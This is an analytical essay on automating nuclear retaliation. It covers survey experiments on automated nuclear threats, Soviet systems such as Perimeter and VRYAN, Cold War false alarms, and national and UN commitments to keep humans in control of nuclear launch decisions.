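Automation creates a second difficulty for the state making the threat. Its leader needs to be able to switch the system off to stop a mistaken launch, but that ability weakens the commitment to retaliate, because the enemy can hope he will use it. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is open to this objection, since a president who can switch it on can presumably switch it off again.

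Both sides can also follow this logic. Throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it and can still swerve. If two rivals turned on automatic systems in the same crisis, each hoping to force the other to yield, neither could easily stop a clash that both wanted to avoid.

### Deterring an attack and protecting an aggressor

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence. Their demand is modest, since the enemy can avoid retaliation by not attacking the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz study a more aggressive use, in which a state seizes territory and threatens nuclear war against anyone who helps the victim. Those it threatens can avoid the risk only by giving up something they value, such as an ally.

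The triggers also differ. Nuclear explosions and the loss of the government are rare and fairly distinctive, but a threat that protects an invasion has to be triggered by conventional military activity, such as a missile launch or approaching aircraft. Such activity is common in wartime, and a sensor could easily confuse one kind with another.

Using automation to make nuclear threats more credible may help an aggressor more than a defender. Many scholars who doubt that nuclear threats work for other purposes accept that they can deter a direct attack on a nuclear-armed state. Automation can add little to a threat that an enemy already believes, but it could add more to one the enemy doubts, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over another state's territory.

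Attempts at this kind of blackmail without automation have a mixed reputation. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation. Sceptics regard the resulting Kargil War as a failure of nuclear blackmail. No state is known to have used an automated launch system for such blackmail, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with experiments.

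### The experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025. Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

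The experiment varied whether humans or an AI would carry out the threat. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

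Three separate groups took part:

- In September 2023, 800 British citizens first read a vaguer warning from Putin, and then about half read each version of the nuclear threat.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 other citizens did a similar experiment. Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override, along with the matching sentence about Putin in the human-controlled version.
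- In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions of the threat, in random order, with the wording from the second survey. Comparing each MP's two answers made a small sample more informative.

The table shows the effect of automating the threat compared with leaving it under human control.

| Question | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Russia use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line? | Average estimate rose 12.3 points | Rose | 39.1% against 38.5%, no significant difference |
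| Should Britain cross the line? | "Strongly opposed" rose from 10.9% to 20% | Opposition rose, but not significantly | Support fell by about 9 points |
| Might Russia use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line? | Rose by over 13 points | Rose | 28.2% against 26.3%, no significant difference |

In their August 2026 account, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation raised the public's belief in the threat by over 13 points. This figure probably comes from the second survey, since they mention more than 1,000 citizens.

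The published article reports p-values for these results. A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if automation had no effect. Assuming standard two-sided tests, the p-values imply rough 95% confidence intervals. For the 12.3-point rise in the first survey, p was below .001, which implies an interval no wider than about 5 to 20 points. For the 9-point fall among MPs, a difference of only about ten of the 117 MPs, p was about .02, which implies an interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. The effect among MPs could therefore be large or almost zero.

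Part of the effect of Putin's threat came from making it explicitly nuclear, whether or not he automated it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the article, compares both nuclear threats with the vaguer warning, which didn't mention nuclear weapons. In the first public survey, 54% were willing to cross the line after the vague warning and 45% after an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, willingness to back down rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale when the threat became explicit, and by another 0.18 when it became automated. But the share of MPs who supported crossing the line was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the vague warning, and most of that difference came from automation. The importance of automation therefore depends partly on how one measures the MPs' answers.

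Schwartz and Horowitz also expected an automated threat to cause a backlash by making the public see Russia as more threatening, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats on any of these measures. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat already alarmed the public so much that automation could add little.

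### Why some MPs backed down

Automation apparently didn't make crossing the line look more dangerous relative to staying out, as it should have if people backed down because they were weighing the risks. In the first public survey, belief in a deliberate response rose by 12.3 points, but belief in an accidental launch rose by slightly more. In the inequality, q and e therefore rose together, and the gap between them barely changed.

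The MPs' answers show the same pattern. On average, they thought nuclear use after crossing the line was more likely than an accidental launch, by 12.2 points when humans were in control and by 10.9 points when the system was automated. An MP who decided only by comparing these two chances would have had slightly less reason to back down from the automated threat. But these are averages of answers to two different questions, and some respondents may have assumed that backing down would end both the crisis and the danger of an accident.

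Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations. First, an MP might give the same best guess for both threats but feel less sure about the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Some MPs may therefore have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Second, MPs may have thought they could justify retreat to voters more easily by blaming an unprecedented machine. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

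The difference matters to a government considering automation. If automated threats frighten people because they are unfamiliar, the effect may fade after people have heard a few. If the threats give politicians an excuse to stay out, they will work best on those who already wanted to. In either case, they would not help an aggressor much against a government determined to defend its ally.

The MPs were also answering a survey about an imaginary war. Few of them are experts on nuclear weapons, and Parliament would not make the decision alone. In a real crisis, ministers would hear from intelligence agencies and allies, and would worry about what Russia might do next if they gave in. A 9-point change in support could change the outcome of a close decision, but it doesn't mean Britain would be 9 points more likely to back down.

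### Proving that the machine is in charge

In the experiment's scenario, British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was on, which removed one of the largest obstacles to automated blackmail. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz think this would be very difficult, because leaders dislike giving up control and no state would share its source code for fear of revealing a weakness.

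They suggest several ways a state could make its claim to have an automatic retaliation system believable. It could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly so that its leader would lose face if the claim proved false, or warn its enemy privately. The claim would be more plausible from a leader who distrusted his own military, or who was losing a war and desperate enough to gamble. The enemy's spies might also find evidence of the system. But a successful test would show only that the machine could launch a missile, not that it was running on a particular day or that the leader had no secret way to stop it.

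The system can have some effect even if an enemy isn't certain it is real. If the enemy thinks there is a one in four chance that it is, a simple calculation gives a quarter of the effect, so the 12.3-point increase in belief would be about 3 points. The effect could be larger if uncertainty itself frightens people, as Schwartz and Horowitz suspect it may have frightened the MPs. They also suggest that a state might stay deliberately vague to keep its enemy worried without the risks of announcing that the system is active.

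The same uncertainty makes it attractive to lie. A state that bluffs successfully gets the benefit of an automated threat without the danger that its own machine will start a war, so it has little reason to build a real system for coercion if the enemy can't tell the difference. But if an enemy exposes the bluff, others may doubt the state's later claims, including true ones. Bluffing also can't assure retaliation, because a pretend system would do nothing after the state's leaders were dead.

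Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch, given the risk of malfunction and hacking. They call the effects they found "meaningful but modest". They worry most about exceptions, such as a government that fears a decapitation strike or is losing a conventional war. Such a government might accept a large risk for a small increase in bargaining power, though it would have to build and test the system before the crisis, or claim to have done so.

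A convincing bluff would also be dangerous. If NATO believed that Russia had an automatic system, it might try to disable the system with a cyberattack or keep its own forces on higher alert. Russian leaders could then interpret these actions as preparations for a first strike and feel pressure to fire early, even though they had never let a machine control any weapon.

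## What nuclear states chose to automate during the Cold War

No state is known to have let a machine start a nuclear war by itself, but the Soviet Union seriously considered it. Its officers disagreed about how much of a retaliatory launch to leave to people, and the United States faced some of the same choices. Both governments feared accidents and surprise attacks, so their decisions can help show whether nuclear caution governed what states automated.

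The Soviet evidence is thin. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that almost no documents on accidents are available, so historians depend on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Much of what outsiders know about Soviet automation comes from retired officers and weapons designers who talked to American researchers during and just after the Soviet collapse.

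### Soviet safeguards against an accidental launch

In the late 1960s a high-level Soviet commission rejected launch on warning and recommended that the country absorb an attack and then retaliate. According to one Soviet official whom Podvig interviewed, the engineers who designed the command system for this strategy aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

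In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for the order. If the early-warning system raised an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Even after sending the preliminary command, the leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation.

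Soviet leaders seem to have feared nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When officers asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

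Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, described a less patient strategy to Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), who wrote *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* for the Pentagon. He said that the main aim was to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack, and that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Podvig thinks the system allowed this but that Soviet planners considered it extremely risky. The 13-second figure shows only how fast the Soviet Union could have sent a launch order, so it doesn't establish which strategy Soviet planners intended to follow.

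### Why the Soviet Union wanted a backup

Waiting for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack made a mistaken launch less likely, but the leaders might be dead by then. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet dead hand, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to really fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe.

Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, explained why the Pershing missiles worried Moscow so much. They could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he concluded that their only possible target was the leadership. His department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept somebody on duty every night.

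Podvig writes that in the 1970s the Soviet Union was confident that many of its missiles would survive an attack and could retaliate if the launch orders reached them. A dead hand helps most in that situation. But Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told the Pentagon's researchers that knowledgeable Soviet leaders doubted that either the missiles or the command system could survive an attack.

### Perimeter step by step

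The backup that the Soviet Union developed was called Perimeter. Accounts of it differ, but Horowitz and colleagues used the interviews and later reporting to reconstruct roughly this sequence:

1. The leaders activate the system during a crisis. It is normally off.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation, ground tremors and a jump in air pressure.
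3. If they find such signs, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. It waits for a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour depending on the account, in case commanders order it to stop.
5. If it receives no such order, it transfers launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
6. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles in their silos.

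On this account Perimeter is only partly automatic. Machines determine whether the conditions for retaliation have been met, and people then decide whether to retaliate. But those people would be fairly junior officers in a bunker, who might know only that the sensors had reported explosions and that they had heard nothing from Moscow, so they would have little information with which to question the machine.

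Podvig gives a slightly different account of the transfer of authority, in which the preliminary command authorises a reserve command post to launch if it confirms nuclear explosions and the loss of both the country's leaders and the General Staff's main command post. The leaders would therefore have approved the arrangement at the start of the crisis, before they knew whether an attack was coming.

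### Did anyone build the fully automatic version?

Korobushin said in December 1992 that the Soviet Union had built a system in which nobody needed to push a button. Sensors would trigger the command rockets, which would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

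Four days later Andrian Danilevich, a retired general who had spent 26 years on the General Staff, contradicted him. Danilevich told Hines that the Soviet Union had built command rockets but rejected the fully automatic version because "it can cause accidental nuclear war".

The following year, Surikov told Hines and colleagues in an interview that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that his institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had both approved it. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, Korobushin, who had told the Americans that the system existed.

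Part of the disagreement may be about the word "automatic". A command rocket transmits its orders automatically even if a person launched it, so an officer could truthfully call such a system automatic. This doesn't explain Korobushin's remark about the button. But the record of his interview comes from notes, while Danilevich's comes from a tape, so the notes may omit a qualification he made.

Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees said the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger for use in crises. Podvig, writing much later and with access to Soviet documents, concludes that the system never operated in that mode. The documents show that officials discussed switching it on during a "threatening period" and warning the enemy, but the idea lacked support among the leadership. His account is probably the best available, though documents can't show what Soviet officers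 would have done in a war.

Perimeter seems to have survived the Soviet Union. Depp and Scharre cite statements by senior Russian officials that it was "combat ready" in 2011 and had been "improved" by 2018. Neither statement makes clear how much of the system is automatic.

### Why the Soviet Union stopped short

Fear of decapitation led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, which supports the view that insecure states take risks. But in most accounts the final step still required a person, and a marshal apparently refused to remove that person even though engineers had a design ready, which supports the view that states are cautious.

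Danilevich's explanation for the refusal partly supports both sides. He feared an accident, but he also thought the country no longer needed the automatic version. Better early warning and missiles that could launch within seconds would give several leaders time to confer. The Soviet Union could also rely on mobile missiles and submarines that would be very hard to destroy, and its planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to retaliate. If these improvements made the automatic trigger easier to reject, the decision matches what the second-strike proposition predicts for a state becoming more secure.

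The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the purpose was to deter the United States. Former officers explained that it was meant to help Soviet leaders wait out an ambiguous warning. That purpose was stabilising, but a system the Americans didn't know about could not reassure them. They also had no reason, in a crisis, to avoid actions that might accidentally trigger it, such as disrupting Soviet communications.

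### A computer that looked for signs of attack

The Soviet Union was less careful with software that only gave advice. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program whose name was a Russian acronym for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack". It compared American and Soviet strength and was meant to alert Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority.

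Soviet intelligence officers knew that their superiors believed the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, and they tended to submit information that fitted this belief. VRYAN then produced alarming assessments, which made the leaders more afraid. Many of those leaders had trained as engineers and may have trusted VRYAN's numbers more than ordinary analysis. In 1983 Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher alert because it feared that the NATO exercise Able Archer was cover for an attack.

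Soviet leaders would probably have been afraid even without VRYAN, and nobody can say how much it added to their fear. But they adopted VRYAN, a program that could encourage a nuclear first strike, at about the time when their military was rejecting a trigger that would have worked only after nuclear explosions. Both decisions kept people in charge of launching weapons, but only the rejection of the trigger reduced the danger of war.

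### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, and a large red screen displayed a missile strike warning.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was responsible for passing such warnings on. He suspected a fault because five missiles would be a strangely small attack and Soviet radars had not detected anything. Podvig adds that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launches. Petrov later put the chance that the attack was real at 50% and said that he'd had "a funny feeling" about it. He correctly reported a malfunction.

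The fact that the radars detected nothing was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. Korobushin said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radars could confirm it only about 14 minutes before. If so, even in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for about a quarter of an hour after the satellite warning. The United States could compare two kinds of sensor early in an attack, but the Soviet Union could not, according to Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). The small number of missiles was therefore probably a better reason to doubt the alarm.

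The standard account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, may give him too much credit. If he had reported an attack, other officers would still have had to evaluate the alarm, the leaders would have had to confer, and they would normally have waited for explosions, which would not have come. Podvig thinks the alarm could still have started the chain of decisions that leads to retaliation. The leaders might have sent the preliminary command, which had a lower threshold because it was not an order to launch. Soviet forces would then have been one step closer to firing during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

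The outcome also doesn't show that the Soviet Union had good procedures for catching a false alarm. Petrov thought the alarm was as likely to be real as false, and another officer with the same doubts could reasonably have reported an attack.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had better sensors than the Soviet Union, but it still had false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a misplaced training tape made screens at several American command centres show a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft left without him. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected any missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

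On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no sense, and staff at the warning centre that had supposedly sent the data saw no attack. Officers concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. The same thing happened three days later.

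Official investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The warning centre constantly sent test messages to check its links to other commands. These looked like real warnings, except that they had zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

In both years the sensors worked properly and the errors arose later, in the computers and communications, so officers could catch them by checking the sensors. Petrov could not do this, because his false report came from the satellite system itself.

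### How the United States sent its launch orders

American officers were willing to automate the steps that followed a decision. The Strategic Air Command Control System, a network that began operating in 1968, could finish sending launch orders after the command centres were lost. The United States also had command rockets, which were Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters. A person had to start the network or launch the rockets.

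Danilevich said the United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. If he was right, the country with the more secure deterrent automated this step first. This shows that secure states also want their orders to get through, but it isn't a direct counterexample to the second-strike proposition, which is about risky automation. The United States is not known to have built anything like Perimeter's sensors or its transfer of authority to a bunker.

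American automation also alarmed the Soviet military. When asked why it had feared an imminent attack in the early 1980s, Korobushin mentioned American flying command centres, which he believed could activate launches with a recording of the president's voice. The United States wanted these aircraft so that it could still retaliate if its ground command centres were destroyed, but Korobushin saw them as a sign that it planned to strike first.

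Automation could undo another safety measure. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other. Both could reportedly restore their wartime targets in about 10 seconds, which probably made them more willing to agree to the change. But Russian missiles were reportedly programmed to return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still have hit the United States.

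### Good control or good luck?

No false alarm has led to nuclear war, and people caught the errors in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Someone could reasonably take this as evidence that the safeguards worked.

Sagan was less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used the history of American nuclear accidents and close calls to compare two theories. The optimistic theory holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology very safely if it makes safety a priority, has backups and learns from its mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. The American record supported Perrow's theory more than Sagan had expected. Backups sometimes created new dangers, and military organisations had reasons to play down their mistakes instead of learning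 from them.

The 1980 alarms fit Sagan's argument well. The test messages were a safety measure, and without them the faulty chip would have had no zeros to change. The alarms also came only seven months after the training-data error in the same warning system. Horowitz and colleagues cite his work as a reason to doubt that military bureaucracies will manage the risks of automation as well as their strong preference for human control might suggest.

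The lack of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 1% every year since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the world would have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 3% a year, the chance would still have been about 10%. The record makes a much higher risk unlikely, but it can't show whether the risk was 1% or the limit of 1 in 10 million that Saltini and Pan suggested.

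We can learn more from the close calls because there are more of them. They suggest that warning systems failed fairly often and that people were good at noticing the failures. But they can't show how often people would notice in a severe crisis, when an attack would seem much more plausible.

### Scoring the cases

The table shows how well each case fits two claims. The caution view is that states avoid automation that makes nuclear war more likely. The second-strike proposition is that they accept riskier automation when they doubt they could retaliate.

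| Case | Caution view | Second-strike proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with duty officers | Mixed: people kept the final step but had little information | Supports: fear of decapitation led to it |
| Rejection of Perimeter's automatic trigger | Supports: fear of an accident was a stated reason | Mixed: a fearful state refused, but its forces were becoming more secure |
| VRYAN | Against: it could encourage a first strike | Supports: leaders feared a surprise attack |
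| Oko alarm, 1983 | Mixed: a person judged the warning, but the display encouraged belief | Little bearing: both superpowers automated detection |
| American alarms, 1979 and 1980 | Mixed: officers checked the sensors, but the system soon failed again | Little bearing: the errors had nothing to do with insecurity |
| American launch orders | Supports: a person had to start the transmission | Mixed: a secure state stopped short of a dead hand but automated early |

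The caution view fits decisions about whether to let a machine launch weapons better than it fits decisions about automating warning and advice. The proposition explains the Soviet choices fairly well, but four of the six cases concern the Soviet Union, and they are not independent, because the same fears and some of the same officers were behind several of them.

### From written rules to machine learning

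All these systems followed rules that people had written, as Horowitz points out for Oko and Perimeter. When a chip failed in 1980, investigators could find it and explain exactly what it had done. A machine-learning system may have no single faulty part to find. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that an enemy could corrupt its training data or feed it false data that it would misidentify with high confidence. An officer who checked the sensors again, as the Americans did in 1979, might then find that their readings matched the machine's assessment.

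Machine learning might also have done better than Oko, for instance by distinguishing a missile's exhaust from other flashes of light. The Cold War failures are therefore a poor guide to how often newer systems would fail.

Engineers in the 1980s could write the conditions for Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, as simple rules, so a state that wants an automatic trigger has not had to wait for machine learning. Machine learning can help with tasks for which nobody can write good rules, such as judging from thousands of reports whether an enemy is preparing to attack. The Soviet Union tried to automate that task with VRYAN despite its fear of nuclear war.

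## What governments have promised about human control

The Soviet Union argued about automatic retaliation in secret. Nuclear-armed states now discuss it in public, and seven of the nine have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. If these promises reflect real restraint, they support at least the weak claim that states will not let a machine decide to launch. But such a promise is easy to make in peacetime, and a government may regret it when it fears losing a war or its leaders.

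The idea of human control became prominent fairly recently. In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements that followed, which differ a good deal in what they cover.

### Informing, deciding, executing and stopping

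In nuclear command, officers and machines inform the leader, the leader decides whether to launch, and the forces carry out the order. Someone also has to decide when to stop. A government that promises human control over only one of these steps can still automate the others.

The United States, Britain and France promised in August 2022 to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The promise, made in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is one of the broadest and covers warning and advice as well as launch. Two months later, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, extended the American promise to the president's decisions to end nuclear use.

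In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a much narrower promise. They affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did not address the information that shapes the decision. It is still the only promise in the Arms Control Association's collection that two nuclear rivals made together at a meeting of their leaders.

The US Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". A later president can't drop this as easily as a posture review, because Congress would have to change the law. But the provision is only a statement of policy about what "should" happen.

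China's November 2025 white paper on arms control is more general. China wrote that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference is vaguer still. According to an unofficial machine translation, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

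The table compares the main texts. "Implied" means that the government took it for granted that a political leader would decide.

| Promise | Informing the leader | Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Ending nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Yes, for critical actions | Implied | Yes, for critical actions | Not mentioned |
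| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes, for critical actions | Implied | Yes, for critical actions | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Not mentioned | Implied | Yes | Not mentioned |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Not mentioned | Only in general terms | Only in general terms | Not mentioned |
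| India's statement, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Possibly, since it covers all "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Russia's report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | Only in general terms | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan's statement to the United Nations | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

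In 2024 Pakistan, like the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The Blueprint repeats the 2022 wording about informing and executing decisions. On paper, Pakistan has therefore accepted a broader limit than the one in its own statement or those in the Chinese and Indian statements above.

In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all critical actions. In 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep one "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. "In all cases" seems to leave no exception for an emergency in which the leaders are dead. But the new text drops the reference to critical actions, so a government might claim to comply if a person took part somewhere in preparing the president's information. There is no sign that the administration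 intended this, and it described the policy as a continuation.

A promise of human control can still allow AI in nuclear forces. In its June 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain guaranteed human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

### Disputes over what human control means

No two of these governments have agreed on what it means for a human to be in the loop. Under a definition the US Defense Department has used for weapons since 2012, a person is in the loop if the weapon needs a human operator to select particular targets and authorise an attack on them. This is clear enough for an air-defence battery, but it is hard to apply to a promise about informing a president. A government could say that a human was in the loop whether an analyst examined the raw data behind an AI-written report or only skimmed the report and forwarded it.

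Russia has used the lack of definitions to argue against international rules. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it accepted human control as an important constraint on AI weapons and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it held that states could exercise control in several ways. Because international law doesn't clearly define phrases such as "meaningful human control," which Pakistan uses in its own promise, Russia opposed putting them into agreements.

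Russia has a point, since a state can't tell whether it or anyone else is keeping a promise whose terms nobody has defined. A government that wanted to avoid a firm commitment could make the same argument. Negotiators could write definitions, as they have for other military terms, but the Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

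Applying the promises to particular systems shows their gaps. Using a computer to launch missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack, with no human decision, would break almost all of them. Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, is harder to judge in the version that left the last step to duty officers. Those officers would have known very little, but they would still have decided whether to launch. Russia could operate such a system today and truthfully say that human judgement played a decisive role, especially if its leaders had to activate the system first.

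Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand includes an automatic mode. They claim that the president, and not the AI, would have made the decision. If they are right, the automatic mode could be consistent with Biden and Xi's statement. It would be much harder to reconcile with the American promise of 2026, because no human would take part in executing the response.

The promises barely cover uncrewed nuclear submarines that fire only on a person's order, or autonomous vessels that hunt a rival's submarines. A government could therefore keep every promise and still, by deploying these vessels, make its rival more tempted to strike first.

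### North Korea's law and Israel's silence

The Arms Control Association's collection includes nothing from North Korea or Israel. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them.

North Korea, by contrast, has publicly committed to an automatic nuclear strike in one situation. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. But if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, the law provides that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to a plan made in advance.

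As written, this trigger is far looser than Perimeter's, which required signs of nuclear explosions and a broken link to the military leadership. North Korea's trigger requires only that its command system be in danger, so a conventional missile aimed at a command bunker might be enough, even if Kim survived and could still give orders.

The law doesn't show that North Korea has a machine to carry it out. "Automatically" could also mean that officers have standing orders to fire without waiting for Kim, which would be a form of pre-delegation. Soviet officers created similar confusion when they called their command rockets automatic.

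North Korea has an obvious reason to threaten automatic retaliation publicly whether or not it can carry it out, because the threat may discourage the United States and South Korea from trying to kill Kim. The law is therefore no better evidence of an automatic system than the other states' promises are of restraint. But it does show that North Korea saw an advantage in advertising automatic retaliation when other nuclear-armed states were beginning to promise human control.

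### The General Assembly's demand for human control

In 2025 Mexico led an effort to write a common rule. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December. Such resolutions do not legally bind states.

The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to report voluntarily to relevant forums, within the limits of national security, on how they carry out those policies. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

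The demand is broader than Biden and Xi's statement because it covers the whole command system. It overlaps a good deal with what the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022, and the Assembly cited the British and French commitment with approval. The request for published policies seems less suited to North Korea, because diplomats normally use "nuclear-weapon states" for the five that the NPT recognises, and North Korea is not one of them.

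No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution, which received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, as RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out.

India explained its position most clearly among the nuclear-armed states that spoke at a committee meeting on 3 November, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its representative said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that the subject needed more discussion, partly because states did not share an understanding of the concepts. The representative also said that AI could improve nuclear command and that nobody should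 stigmatise a whole technology.

The American representative did not discuss the resolution in that speech, and referred delegates to a joint statement in which the United States, Britain and France explained their votes on several nuclear texts. Israel's representative explained Israel's votes on two other resolutions. Russia's complaint about undefined terms would apply to "human control and oversight", but Russia made it a year earlier about military AI in general, so it isn't a stated reason for this vote.

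States without nuclear weapons raised some of the same doubts as India. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought that the text did not adequately cover what is special about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, and could have included more on how AI might help prevent a nuclear war. Egypt, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had tried to win over the nuclear-armed states by giving up much of the original ambition, and said that those states had "still elected to turn their back".

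In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian research institute ORF, Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat argue that the major nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution because they wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain their strategy. This is plausible because a government can interpret and change a policy it announced itself, but if it accepts a demand from the Assembly, it invites other states to ask how it is complying.

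A vote against the nuclear resolution is weak evidence that a government plans to automate its nuclear forces. The United States voted against several other disarmament texts that autumn, one of them because of the cost of a new expert group. The United States and Russia also opposed the broader resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The nuclear resolution got only 115 votes in committee, with 8 against and 44 abstentions. Many governments that were willing to discuss military AI in general were evidently more hesitant about nuclear command.

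The Assembly placed the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India repeated at a committee meeting on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. India again acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

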